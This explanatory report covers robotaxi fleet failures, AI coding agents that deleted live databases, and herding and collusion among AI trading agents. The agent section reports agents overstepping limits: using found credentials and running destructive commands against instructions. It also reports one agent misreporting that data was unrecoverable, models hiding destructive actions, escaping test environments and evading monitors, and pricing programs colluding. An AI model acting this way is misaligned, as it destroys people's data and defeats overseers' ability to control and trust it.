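On March 31, 2026, robotaxis from Baidu's Apollo Go service began stalling on the roads of Wuhan. *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (Caixin Global, 2026) reports that the first car stopped at 8:57 p.m. and that the local fleet had more than 1,000 cars. Reuters (2026) reported that, according to a traffic police officer, at least 100 were affected. Some had stopped on elevated highways. Police said that passengers got out safely and nobody was injured. But *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) reports that some people were stranded for hours and that videos showed other vehicles hitting the stopped cars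 from behind.

The police blamed a "system failure" and said the next day that they were still investigating the cause. Apollo Go's customer service told local media that there had been network problems, according to EVMagz, but Baidu had given no official explanation. A lost connection, a faulty server or a bad software update could stop many cars at once. The reports describe nothing unusual on the roads that evening, so the fault was probably in something the cars shared. In San Francisco, by contrast, the shared cause was outside the cars, and they stopped as the queue for help grew.

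China then suspended new autonomous vehicle licences nationwide, according to S&P Global's *Mainland China halts new Level 4 robo-taxi licenses*. A pause in licensing keeps fleets from growing while officials look for the cause, but it does not fix any fault in the cars already on the road. Without a published explanation, other robotaxi companies also cannot check whether they have the same weakness.

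### Freeways and closed lanes

Waymo also began offering freeway rides to the public in November 2025, in the San Francisco Bay Area, Phoenix and Los Angeles, according to CyberGuy's *Waymo recalls robotaxis over construction-zone risk*. Freeways have no traffic lights or crossings, but road crews close lanes with cones and work a few feet from fast traffic.

When a carmaker finds a safety defect, it must file a recall with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator. Waymo owns its cars, so it can usually remedy a defect by sending them new software or limiting where they drive. It filed five such recalls in the twelve months after the freeway rides began.

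| Recall filed | Fault | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Driving past stopped school buses | Software, already installed in November 2025 |
| May 2026 | Slowing but not stopping for flooded lanes on faster roads | At first, limits on where and in what weather the cars drove |
| June 2026 | Entering freeway construction zones | Software, installed by June 29 |
| November 2026 | Entering closed freeway lanes | In development, with no freeway driving until then |
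| November 2026 | Failing to stay stopped for a police officer's signals | Software, already installed on November 6 |

The June recall covered 3,871 vehicles. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists six events in Phoenix in April, five on the same day, when cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars learned about closures. On May 18, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where crews were working. The software had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, had failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. Waymo restricted freeway driving again, began installing new software on June 16, and started returning to freeways on June 25.

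Cars were still entering closed lanes that autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the recall documents list eight events between October 1 and November 6 and three more on November 9, none involving a collision or an injury. On November 11, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. A spokesperson told KQED (*‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, 2026) that the cars posed an "imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering active construction zones, despite the restrictions and corrective actions that followed the events of May 18. The ban will last until Waymo shows it has effectively corrected the problem.

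Waymo then stopped freeway driving in every other state and filed its second freeway recall, which covered all 4,488 of its driverless cars. At the end of November, it was still working on a remedy. The June update may have fixed the errors it was written for, since lanes also close for reasons other than construction, but it did not make the cars safe to use around closures in general.

Such a fix would be hard to test on a small scale. Eight events in 37 days is about one every four or five days across the whole fleet. If events occurred independently at that rate, Waymo would need two weeks of normal freeway service for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. With a tenth of the cars, it would need about 20 weeks. A staged release would have exposed CrowdStrike's fault within minutes, but a fault this rare could go unnoticed through several stages.

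The events also came in groups, since cars with the same software are likely to misread the same closure. A thousand cars passing one set of cones provide far less evidence about the software than cars passing a thousand different closures. But because the errors are grouped, an operator could limit them by closing a stretch of road to the whole fleet as soon as the first car goes wrong there. The June remedy included better identification of planned closures and more help from remote workers for cars that enter one. That help would add to the workers' load if many cars needed it at once.

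### Whether the school bus fix worked

American drivers must generally stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out, because children may be crossing. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), from Waymo's December 2025 recall, explained that the company's cars could slow down or stop for a bus and then set off again too early. Waymo had finished updating the cars on November 17.

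The incidents continued, and the NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, is examining several in Austin, Texas, including two from January 2026. In one Austin case, a remote worker in Michigan helped a car before it illegally passed a school bus, according to International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026).

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a "recall query" into 2,895 Waymo cars to assess whether the update was adequate. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA knew of happened after the update. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) notes that a query is not a finding and that Waymo says it has had no citations since March.

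The number of incidents alone is not enough to tell whether the update helped, because the fleet has grown and schools had more reason to look for violations after the first reports. If the cars meet three times as many stopped buses and the chance of passing each one falls by half, the total number of incidents still rises by 50%. NHTSA would need to know what share of the stopped buses the cars passed before and after the update. But the later incidents do show that the update, which the recall had described as the remedy, did not eliminate the problem.

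### Fewer crashes and larger failures

Waymo has strong evidence that its cars crash less than human drivers do. At the San Francisco hearing, its representative Michael Magee cited 88% fewer crashes causing serious injury or worse in the city. The company claims 95% fewer serious crashes across its whole fleet, according to Rivers. Campus Safety's *Waymo Issues Recall After Self-Driving Cars Pass Stopped School Buses* reports that its safety chief, Mauricio Peña, said the cars had twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians.

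These are the company's own figures, and it is hard to choose a fair group of human drivers for comparison, but the differences are large. Waymo reported in February 2026 that its fleet was driving four million miles a week. At that rate, the fleet takes about 69 weeks to cover the 275 million miles that RAND's 2016 calculation required.

The crash figures can be right even though the fleet failed badly in the blackout, because they measure only crashes per mile. They leave out failures such as a car holding up an ambulance for 40 minutes or driving through a construction zone without hitting anybody. The blackout also lasted only hours, so even a much higher crash rate in that time would hardly have changed an average over a hundred million miles.

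Harm from crashes and harm from fleet-wide stops can be added together. Suppose, using invented numbers, that human drivers would seriously injure 100 people a year over the distance a fleet drives, and that the robotaxis injure 12. Once every ten years, the whole fleet stops during a disaster, and 50 people are seriously harmed because help reaches them late. That adds an average of 5 a year, for a total of 17 instead of 100. The robotaxis are still much safer overall, but the 50 cases all come on one day, when hospitals and ambulance crews are already at their busiest.

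As the fleet grows, the number of crashes avoided rises roughly in proportion to the distance driven, but the harm from a stoppage may rise faster, because traffic can get around a few stopped cars but not around thousands. A fleet ten times as large would prevent 880 serious injuries a year in ordinary driving. If the harm from stoppages grew with the square of the fleet's size, they would cause an average of 500 serious injuries a year, offsetting more than half of that benefit even though each car drove as well as before.

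Waymo's mileage provides little evidence about how often such stoppages will happen or how bad they will be, because each citywide emergency tests the whole fleet only once. The next emergency may also differ from the December 2025 power cut, when the cars could still reach the remote workers, though the answers came late. Smith points out that if the power cut had taken down all wireless communications, the cars could not have received any remote help.

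## How AI agents deleted or damaged live systems in 2025 and 2026

AI agents have caused harm by acting when they should have waited, unlike the Waymo cars that blocked streets in San Francisco because they were waiting for a person to confirm that it was safe to go. On April 24, 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software runs car rental businesses. The agent did this with a single command that nobody had asked for and that didn't need approval.

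### From suggestions to commands

An AI agent consists of a language model and an ordinary program around it. The program sends the model the task, standing instructions and a list of tools. The model writes the next step, the program carries it out and returns the result, and the cycle repeats. A coding agent may read a file, change a line, run a test, get an error message and try something else dozens of times before the model writes that the task is finished.

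The model only produces text, so the damage from a mistake depends on what the surrounding program can do with that text. A user who sees each command before it runs can refuse a wrong one, and a program that can reach only a test copy can't damage the live system. A live system is at risk if the program runs commands without asking and has a credential, such as a password or digital key, that allows it to delete data there. The loss is permanent only if the system deletes data immediately and nobody has a separate copy.

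Even a very low error rate per step adds up over long tasks. An agent that takes 50 steps per task and makes a destructive mistake once in 100,000 steps will make one every 2,000 tasks on average. A user who has approved a few hundred harmless steps has some reason to stop checking, but that record covers only steps that the user checked.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, described the loss the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, a test copy of its system. When it ran into a credential mismatch, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data.

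The agent needed a key to delete the volume, and it found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created this key, called an API token, to add and remove web addresses for its services. (An API is the part of a service that takes instructions from other programs.) Railway's API accepted the token and deleted the volume, which held the live data. Crane says it took nine seconds.

The backups that PocketOS could see disappeared with the volume, and its newest other copy was three months old. The next day, a Saturday, people arrived to pick up rental cars, and the rental companies had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the companies reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation e-mails.

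More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell Crane whether it could recover the data. It later recovered the data. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab writes that the company keeps disaster backups at another site, even for customers who have not set up their own. Leib (2026) reports in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* that by April 30, both Crane and Railway said PocketOS had its data back.

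| Possible barrier | At PocketOS |
|---|---|
| Keeping test work away from live data | The agent was working on the test copy but deleted a volume with live data |
| Instructions not to run destructive commands | The agent had them and ran the command anyway |
| A key with limited access | The token gave access to the whole account |
| A confirmation step | The API had none |
| A delay before deletion | 48 hours on Railway's website, none in the API |
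| A separate backup | Railway's off-site copies survived |

The only safeguard that worked was the last one, a snapshot that Railway keeps in case a whole volume is lost. It would not have helped with every kind of deletion. In a thread on Railway's forum, *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, another customer, who had deleted data inside a database, asked for the same recovery. The reply called the two cases "very different scenarios" because PocketOS had lost a whole volume.

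### Cursor, Anthropic and Railway

Press accounts disagree about whose products were involved. Cursor, the agent that deleted the data, comes from a San Francisco company separate from Anthropic, but Mallett (2026) writes in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* that Anthropic operates it. According to Crane, PocketOS was using Cursor with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, and the key belonged to PocketOS's account at Railway. Some later accounts say that PocketOS permanently lost recent data, which contradicts what Crane and Railway were saying by the end of April.

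Crane and Railway disagree about how much access Railway's tokens gave. Crane wrote that every token gave full access. Abdelwahab replied that Railway already offered narrower tokens, limited to one workspace or one project, but conceded that its website did not make clear which one to choose. Railway is probably right about its own system, and both sides agree on the most important point, that the token could do far more than PocketOS needed. The Daily WTF, a website about programming mistakes, criticised PocketOS for storing such a token in its code.

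The lack of a deletion delay in Railway's API was a latent fault. The API had always carried out any instruction that came with a valid token, and customers' scripts relied on that. A script does only what its author wrote, and an engineer has normally tested it. People who deleted a volume by hand used the website, where they had 48 hours to cancel the deletion. Then agents began calling the API directly, a use Railway had not designed it for. Crane reports that Railway's chief executive responded to the news by saying "We have evals for this", meaning tests of how AI agents behave. Railway continually tests its own agent, but Cursor's agent did not go through Railway's agent. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to the API.

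When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test copy, and it listed the rules it had broken. Crane calls this a confession, but the explanation may not match what caused the deletion, because a model writes it afterwards from the text of the conversation. It is more certain that the rules were in the agent's instructions and did not stop it, and Crane concludes that such instructions are "advisory, not enforcing".

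### Replit, Amazon, a personal website and a television series

In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was trying out an agent from Replit, whose service lets people build programs by describing what they want. Lemkin had told the agent to make no changes, but it deleted a live database with records of more than 1,200 executives. It then wrongly told him that nobody could undo the deletion. Lemkin posted the conversations, and Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly confirmed the deletion. Replit then began separating test databases from live ones. Cyera's *The Helpful Agent Problem Part I* notes that OWASP, a non-profit organisation that publishes lists of software risks, includes the case among those with no attacker.

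Four unnamed people told the Financial Times that in mid-December 2025, engineers at Amazon's cloud business let its coding agent, Kiro, change a system that customers use. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate" part of it, and the interruption lasted 13 hours, according to The Decoder. Amazon disputes the account and blames "user error", specifically a role with the wrong access settings. It says the interruption affected only Cost Explorer, which shows customers their spending, in one of its 39 regions, and that no customer contacted it about the problem. It also says the newspaper's report of a second outage is "entirely false". A spokesperson added that Kiro requests authorisation by default before it acts, according to PYMNTS's *AWS Denies Report That Service Outage Was Caused by AI Coding Tool*.

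The two accounts conflict less than Amazon's tone suggests. A role with too much access explains how Kiro could delete something but not why it did, and Amazon's statement does not describe what Kiro did. Amazon sells Kiro, so it has a reason to blame the settings. After the outage, it also began requiring a second person's review for access to live systems. The outage is certain and Kiro's part in it is likely, but the details come from unnamed sources.

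*«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* (Antipov, 2026) reports the third case, for which the only source is a developer's post on Reddit. In July 2026, the developer connected Claude Opus 5 to the live database of a personal website and let it run commands by itself. The agent ran a command that compares two versions of a database's structure. The command needs an empty scratch database to work in, and the agent gave it the address of the live one. Because the command clears any scratch database it is given, it cleared all 22 tables of the live database, including the site's users and reviews. The developer could recover most of the data.

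In this case, the agent never ran a command meant to delete anything, so a safeguard that checked only for words such as "delete" or "drop" would have let the comparison through. A key that could read the live database but not change it would have prevented the loss.

A person, not an AI agent, probably deleted the finished second series of the Swedish television show *The Challenge Sverige*. On October 14, 2026, the newspaper Aftonbladet reported, citing unnamed sources, that a production company had let an AI agent into its server and that the agent had deleted the series. The broadcaster, TV4, confirmed a technical breakdown but said it knew nothing about AI, according to Örn (2026), in *TV4 skjuter upp premiär*. The story spread abroad the same day, for example in Landymore (2026), in *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show*. TV4 then investigated and found that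 a person had deleted the series by mistake and the backup had failed, as Priestley (2026) reports in *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*. The raw footage survived, so the producers could edit the series again, and the premiere moved to 2027. TV4 was investigating its own programme, so its finding is not independent, but no one has made another investigation public.

### How often agents fail in tests

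The closest figures to an accident rate come from tests that AI developers run on their own models. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's findings, gives failure rates on a test of whether a model takes destructive actions in a live system. OpenAI tested whether a model given a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target, and Tenten reports that OpenAI also tested for unintended behaviour when a model operates a computer.

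| Test | Model | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Destructive actions (Anthropic) | Claude Opus 4.5 | 25.0% |
| | Claude Opus 4.6, used at PocketOS | 8.2% |
| | Claude Mythos Preview | 0.8% |
| Going beyond the target (OpenAI) | GPT-5.6 Sol, without the usual safeguards | 48% |
| | GPT-6 Astra | 0% |
| Unintended behaviour on a computer (OpenAI) | GPT-5.6 Sol | 22.0% |
| | GPT-6 Astra | 2.4% |

These are not rates for ordinary use, because the developers build such tests from situations in which a model is likely to go wrong. To get from a test to real use, one would also need to know how often such situations arise and how often the agent has the access to do damage. Suppose that one session in 1,000 resembles the test, and that in a tenth of those the agent could delete live data. With Opus 4.6, the expected number of deletions per million sessions would be

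1,000,000 × 0.001 × 0.082 × 0.1 = 8.2

With Mythos Preview, the number of deletions would be 0.8. If people then used agents ten times as much, it would return to about 8, even though the model was ten times safer. The two shares in this example are invented, and changing either changes the result in proportion.

Astra improved less on a test closer to real work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that, in a simulation with more than 54,000 tasks from the company's own use of its coding agent, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. On the test of going beyond the target, the rate had fallen from 48% to zero. OpenAI had designed that test after a serious incident earlier in the year, so it covers a kind of failure the company was working hard to remove. Zero failures in 500 runs, for example, would still allow a rate of up to 0.6% by the rule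 of three. A few days after publishing the card, OpenAI added a caution that the absence of failures in its tests does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), GPT-5.6 went beyond what users intended more often than GPT-5.5 did, "though absolute rates remain low". A company that gave its agents more access because one model had worked well could therefore have more accidents after switching to a newer model.

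### Why 188 incidents give no rate

The best-known count is *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, published by the security company Cyera. Halamish and Tokarev (2026) collected 7,246 public reports from September 2023 to May 2026, sorted them with an AI model and reviewed the results by hand. They found 188 cases in which an AI system harmed an organisation without an attacker. The largest group, 65 cases, involved deleted data or code. Others involved money. In one, a user asked an agent to close a single trade, and it moved nearly all of the user's available balance to another account.

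To turn the count into a rate, one would need to know how many sessions there were and what share of the incidents became public:

rate = reported incidents / (share reported × sessions)

| Share of incidents reported | Sessions | Incidents per million sessions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1 billion | 1.9 |
| 1 in 100 | 1 billion | 19 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 million | 1,880 |

All three rows start from the same 188 reports, and the highest rate is a thousand times the lowest. Halamish and Tokarev believe that companies do not disclose many incidents, but they do not estimate the share or count the sessions.

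They also report that cases rose steeply, from 27 between January and November 2025 to many more from December onwards, and link the rise to the spread of coding agents. That is plausible, but as with Waymo's school bus incidents, wider use and closer attention could raise the count even if each agent had become safer.

The list has other weaknesses. Its categories add up to 218 cases, not 188, and one category includes robotaxis that stopped in the road, which are not the kind of agent that runs commands. It also describes PocketOS as having lost some data permanently. Cyera sells protection against this kind of damage, so it gains if the problem looks large. The list is still useful as a record of what can go wrong, and 188 cases, even with some errors, are too many to dismiss as the mistakes of a few careless users.

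### Permission mistakes and searching agents

Amazon's explanation of the Kiro outage reflects a common view that these accidents result from ordinary mistakes in granting access, and that any tool or person could have caused them. IANS's *I Violated Every Principle* (2026) similarly blames the PocketOS loss on human design choices, such as giving the agent too much access and keeping the backups with the data. There is much to support this view. A tired employee could have deleted the same volume with the same token. Adversa AI, another security company, reviewed nine cases of destroyed data and found that the agent was usually pursuing a correct and routine goal, such as clearing temporary files. The damage came from details such as a misplaced quotation mark in a command.

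But the access mistakes had often done no harm for some time before the agents found them. A script uses the key its author gave it, so a token with too much access can lie in an unrelated file for years without effect. An agent that lacks a key can look for others, and if it tries several, the one that works will tend to be the one with too much access. A person might do the same, but most employees would hesitate to delete something at work with a key they had found by chance. Abdelwahab adds that an agent often can't reliably tell a test system from a live one, and tends to keep going after a mistake when a person would stop and ask for help. Railway has an interest in blaming the agent, as Crane had in blaming the suppliers.

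The developers' disclosures support the second view. In July 2026, OpenAI and then Anthropic disclosed that their models had left test environments or entered other organisations' systems without permission, according to TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026). The companies had set up the test environments to contain the models, so careless users cannot explain what happened. In response, OpenAI tightened its controls on training and testing, and it now monitors its strongest models with a system that alerts people who can stop them. In August, the UK government's AI Security Institute reported an incident in its own tests.

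Both views are partly right. An agent's access determines how much damage a wrong step can do, while its behaviour affects how often someone's old mistake with a key or a setting leads to such a step. Limiting access is the better first remedy because it would have prevented the PocketOS loss under either view. But a company can limit only the access it knows about, and PocketOS did not know what its token could do.

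Agents can also misreport what they have done in ways a faulty script cannot. The evidence is mixed. The agent that cleared the personal website's database stopped and reported the damage without being asked, and the one at PocketOS described its actions when Crane asked. Replit's agent wrongly said the data was beyond recovery. In Anthropic's tests, Claude Opus 4.6 and early versions of Mythos Preview took destructive actions several times without disclosing them, while the final version of Mythos Preview did not, according to *Reckless Agentic Behavior*. Halamish and Tokarev list 23 cases of hidden errors, such as invented records or test results that concealed broken code.

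A company that relies on an agent's own reports during a trial could count some of these failures as successes. It can check the reports against a separate record of the commands the agent ran, or read the reasoning the model writes before it acts. Reading the reasoning may be becoming less reliable. OpenAI found that Astra was less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its written reasoning, and that Astra could sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors, though mostly in tests where researchers had told it to try.

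## What happens when many AI agents act in the same market

Many AI agents can cause harm together even if each behaves acceptably alone. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database made an obvious mistake, but an agent that sells a customer's 300 shares after bad news may be acting sensibly. If hundreds of agents sell the same shares within a few minutes, the price can collapse. By September 2026, the American broker Robinhood had reported more than 150,000 accounts for trading by AI agents, according to Wang and Saxena. Almost all evidence on how such agents affect one another still comes from simulations.

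### How 300 agents turned a headline into a crash

Wang and Saxena, computer scientists at Texas A&M University, first measured how three language models, Gemini 3.5 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, trade on their own. Each model responded three times to each of 108 market situations. In every situation the model owned 300 shares and could buy, sell or hold. The situations differed in the stock, the recent price change and whether the position had already lost money. Half included an unsourced headline saying that the SEC was investigating the company's accounts.

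DeepSeek and Gemini sold every time they saw the headline, and Luna sold 77% of the time. When they sold, they nearly always sold all 300 shares. Without the headline, Luna never traded, DeepSeek usually sold after a large fall if its position was losing money, and Gemini sometimes bought after a fall.

The researchers then put up to 800 agents that decided in these ways into a simulated market for a single stock worth $100 a share. Each agent held 300 shares and made a decision every four minutes, about as long as one published trading agent takes. Other programs bought the stock whenever its price fell below $100. The table shows the deepest price fall, averaged over 50 runs, with 400 agents using the same model.

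| Event | No agents | Luna | Gemini | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake headline | 0.1% | 9.6% | 9.5% | 9.6% |
| Sale of 120,000 shares over ten minutes | 2.6% | 2.6% | 4.6% | 6.7% |
| Sale of 220,000 shares over five minutes | 9.2% | 9.2% | 10.8% | 17.3% |

Wang and Saxena counted any fall of at least 5% as a flash crash. After the headline, 100 DeepSeek agents caused a crash in 2% of runs, 150 agents in 30%, 200 agents in 92%, and 300 agents in every run. A trial with only 100 agents would therefore have looked fairly safe.

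The speed of the selling explains most of this. The programs that bought below $100 took 80 shares a second for each dollar the price had fallen, so the price roughly settles where

fall in dollars = shares sold per second / 80

Selling 120,000 shares over ten minutes means selling 200 a second, which lowers the price by $2.50. If 400 agents together hold the same number of shares and all sell within four minutes, they sell 500 a second and the price falls by $6.25. The price fell further in the simulation, probably because the orders arrived unevenly and each sale moved the price more as the market became volatile.

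The price recovered within minutes, but the agents' owners did not get their shares back. With 400 agents, the owners ended up 5.2% worse off than if they had kept their shares. The crash in the last row deepened to 35.9% when 400 DeepSeek agents made decisions every minute instead of every four.

Two familiar safeguards did badly. The trading pause that American exchanges apply to large stocks never started in 300 headline runs because it compares the price with a five-minute average, which was also falling. A stop-loss rule that sold each position after a 3% loss turned 400 of 450 shocks into price falls of more than half, because each sale pushed other agents past their loss limits, the same feedback loop as in crypto liquidations.

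### What the simulation leaves out

The simulated share trades thinly, and it takes more agents to crash a deeper market. With five times the depth, it took 1,500 agents. That is only about 1% of Robinhood's agent accounts, but they would all have to hold the same share and act on the same model's decisions.

The agents also all ran on the same four-minute cycle, which real agents would not do. When Wang and Saxena gave each agent its own cycle of between one and ten minutes, 400 agents caused a crash after the headline in 13% of runs, down from 100%, and 600 agents caused one in 97%. Splitting each sale into smaller orders also raised the number of agents needed for a crash, but did not prevent crashes.

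The other traders in the simulation always knew the share was worth $100 and kept buying. In the Flash Crash of 2010, many buyers withdrew, so a real fall could be worse than the simulated one. But real traders could also check a headline and tell others it was false, which nobody in the simulation did.

The decisions came from only nine answers per market state, which matters most for Gemini because it seldom sold on price alone. When the researchers resampled those answers, the share of runs in which 800 Gemini agents turned the ten-minute sale into a crash ranged from none to all. The result for the headline is firmer, because Luna made a fresh decision for each agent after the headline in ten runs with 200 agents, and the market crashed in nine.

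Tests on famous past events can also make a model look more careful than it is. Wang and Saxena showed the models the false 2013 tweet about explosions at the White House. When the tweet named President Obama, Gemini sold in 28% of cases, and most of its other replies mentioned the hack behind it or called it a hoax. When they changed the name to "the President", Gemini sold in 96% of cases. Luna almost always held, usually on the grounds that the report was unconfirmed.

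### Why different models make the same mistakes

Copies of one model have learned the same things, so they tend to give similar answers to the same question. Different models' answers overlap too, because their developers train them on much of the same text and towards similar goals. Researchers have not settled how much each cause matters.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often more than 350 models made the same mistakes. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen at random. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when different companies had made them. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models which got a question wrong chose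 the same wrong option 87% of the time, often because it was tempting.

Shared errors weaken a majority vote. Suppose several models each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 80% of the time. In the middle column below, all the models are wrong together on 10% of questions, and each makes its other mistakes independently.

| Models voting | All errors independent | Half of errors shared | All errors shared |
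|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 3 | 90% | 87% | 80% |
| 9 | 98% | 90% | 80% |
| 1,000 | Almost 100% | 90% | 80% |

With half of the errors shared, no number of extra models can raise the majority's accuracy above 90%.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested this with nine models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, and Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. Independent models with the same error rates would have reached about 94% by voting, but the nine reached 72.0%, hardly better than the best single model's 71.8%. If *k* models have an average correlation of *r* between their errors, they are worth about

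*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

independent votes. With nine models and a correlation of 0.391, that is 2.2. Some of the sentences are ambiguous, so a few of the shared errors may be reasonable disagreements with the human majority. But the Colombian law questions gave a similar result, with a vote among 15 models scoring 84.3% and the best single model 90.5%.

When many traders set a price, their separate misjudgements partly cancel out. Suppose that 10,000 traders each misjudge a share's value by about $10. If their errors are independent, their average estimate is off by about 10 cents. If the correlation between their errors is 0.5, it is off by about $7, and adding more traders barely reduces the error. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between three leading models' errors on forecasting questions, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters.

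Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, looked for shared behaviour in how models trade. They gave seven models 64 market scenarios and removed the part of each decision explained by the gap between price and value. About half of the remaining variation was common to the models, so averaging across the models could not remove it. More capable models behaved more alike, but whether models came from the same company made no clear difference. With only seven models, that comparison is tentative.

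Acting alike is not always harmful. Ross and colleagues also simulated a market in which language models traded alongside programs that bought and sold at random. When the models had accurate information, the price followed the stock's true value more closely as the models made up more of the market. The researchers then gave every model eight comments per round, all claiming that the stated value was 25% to 30% too high. In a market of only these models, the average pricing error was five to seven times as large as with random traders alone. This was a severe test, because the comments also told the models to trade on the lower value and there were no better-informed traders to trade against them.

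### Whether variety breaks the herd

Wang and Saxena tested whether agents would cause fewer crashes if they acted less alike. They gave the agents five kinds of investor to imitate, including a cautious retiree and a day trader. With 200 DeepSeek agents, the share of headline runs that crashed fell from 92% to 4%, but with 400, every run still crashed. Luna agents imitating momentum traders sold when prices fell, which Luna had not done under the original instructions, so 400 Luna agents caused a crash in every run of the ten-minute sale, when before they had caused none.

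Mixing the three models helped less after the headline than when prices fell for other reasons, because all three sold in response to the headline. In the five-minute sale, mixing them reduced the deepest fall from 17.3% with DeepSeek alone to 12.8%. Doubling the demand from traders who bought below $100 prevented the crash after the headline with 200 agents but not with 400.

Experiments on price bubbles also give mixed results. *Machine Spirits* (2026) found that prices stayed close to the share's fair value when every trader used the same frontier model, while some markets with a mix of models were more volatile because one model learned to exploit another. *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) found that one version of Meta's Llama model produced severe bubbles and a newer version almost none. Pairing a steadier model with a bubble-prone one sometimes calmed the market, but in other pairings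 the steadier model followed the bubble-prone one. Mixing models therefore helps only if some of the agents react differently to the particular event and have enough money to affect prices.

*AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of research on trading agents, describes experiments at the US Federal Reserve in which language models copied others less than people did and relied mostly on their own information. This is the best evidence against the fear of herding, but it applies only to herding in which traders follow the crowd against their own judgement. It does not cover the fake headline, where each agent reaches the same conclusion separately. The survey also cites a study in which models copied analysts' ratings that appeared in their instructions, so agents that ignore one another may still all follow the same analyst.

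### Programs that learned not to compete

Trading programs can also harm others by learning to cooperate with each other, even without a shared mistake or false news. This happens in experiments with reinforcement learning, in which a program tries different actions and learns from the rewards. In Q-learning, a common version, the program keeps a table of the profit it expects from each action in each situation. If the table lists $10 for an action that then earns $20, a program that gives new results a weight of 10% raises the figure to $11. The program usually takes the action with the highest figure but sometimes tries others.

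*Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) describes an experiment from 2020 in which pricing programs learned to keep prices above the competitive level and to punish rivals that cut theirs. Suppose two sellers each earn $10 a day at a high price. One cuts its price and earns $16 that day, but the other responds with a price war in which both earn $6 a day. If the war lasts three days, the first seller makes $34 over the four days instead of $40, so the programs can learn that undercutting is unprofitable without communicating with each other.

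Newer pricing programs can learn to collude quickly. Frick (2026) simulated two firms whose programs had access only to market prices and their own profits (*Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*). The programs could reach high prices within 50,000 rounds, or about five weeks at one price change a minute. In 36% of the simulations, they had learned to punish a single price cut harshly enough to make it unprofitable.

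Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) found similar behaviour among simulated speculators in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*. Several programs with private information about an asset learned to trade on it less aggressively than they would have if they were competing. They made larger profits, but prices became less informative and trading became harder for everyone else.

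The speculators reached this result in two ways, which Goldstein called "artificial intelligence" and "artificial stupidity" in slides for the ECB's 2026 forum. When there was little random trading, the programs learned to punish one another for trading too much, like the sellers in the price war. When there was a lot, a flaw in how they learned made them trade too cautiously. If an aggressive trade loses money through bad luck, the program lowers its estimate of that trade's value and stops trying it, so the estimate is never corrected. An estimate raised by good luck does get corrected, because the program keeps making the trade.

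In *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, the financial writer Aaron Brown (2025) argues that "collusion" requires a secret agreement, which the researchers themselves say did not exist. An agreement matters for deciding whether anyone broke the law, but other traders lose the same amount with or without one. A more serious objection is that high prices alone do not show cooperation. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) tested language models in auctions where buyers and sellers both make offers, and concluded that their prices may settle above the competitive level even when they are not cooperating. Frick's results are harder to explain this way, because he checked what happened when one program cut its price.

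In 2026, Dou, Goldstein and Ji extended their work to bubbles. In Aldridge and Krawciw's summary, the outcome depended on market conditions. In some, the programs failed to coordinate and traded against the bubble separately, which steadied prices, but in others they learned to ride the bubble together. A trader who sells an overpriced asset alone loses money if others keep buying, so each program can do better by waiting to sell as long as the rest also wait.

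Programs that plan ahead may start price bubbles themselves. In *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning*, they did so when many other traders bought because prices were rising and sold because prices were falling. The programs pushed the price up together and then sold to these traders, causing a sharp reversal. Nobody had told the programs to coordinate, and a test of one program alone could not have shown that they would.

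### Live markets and central banks

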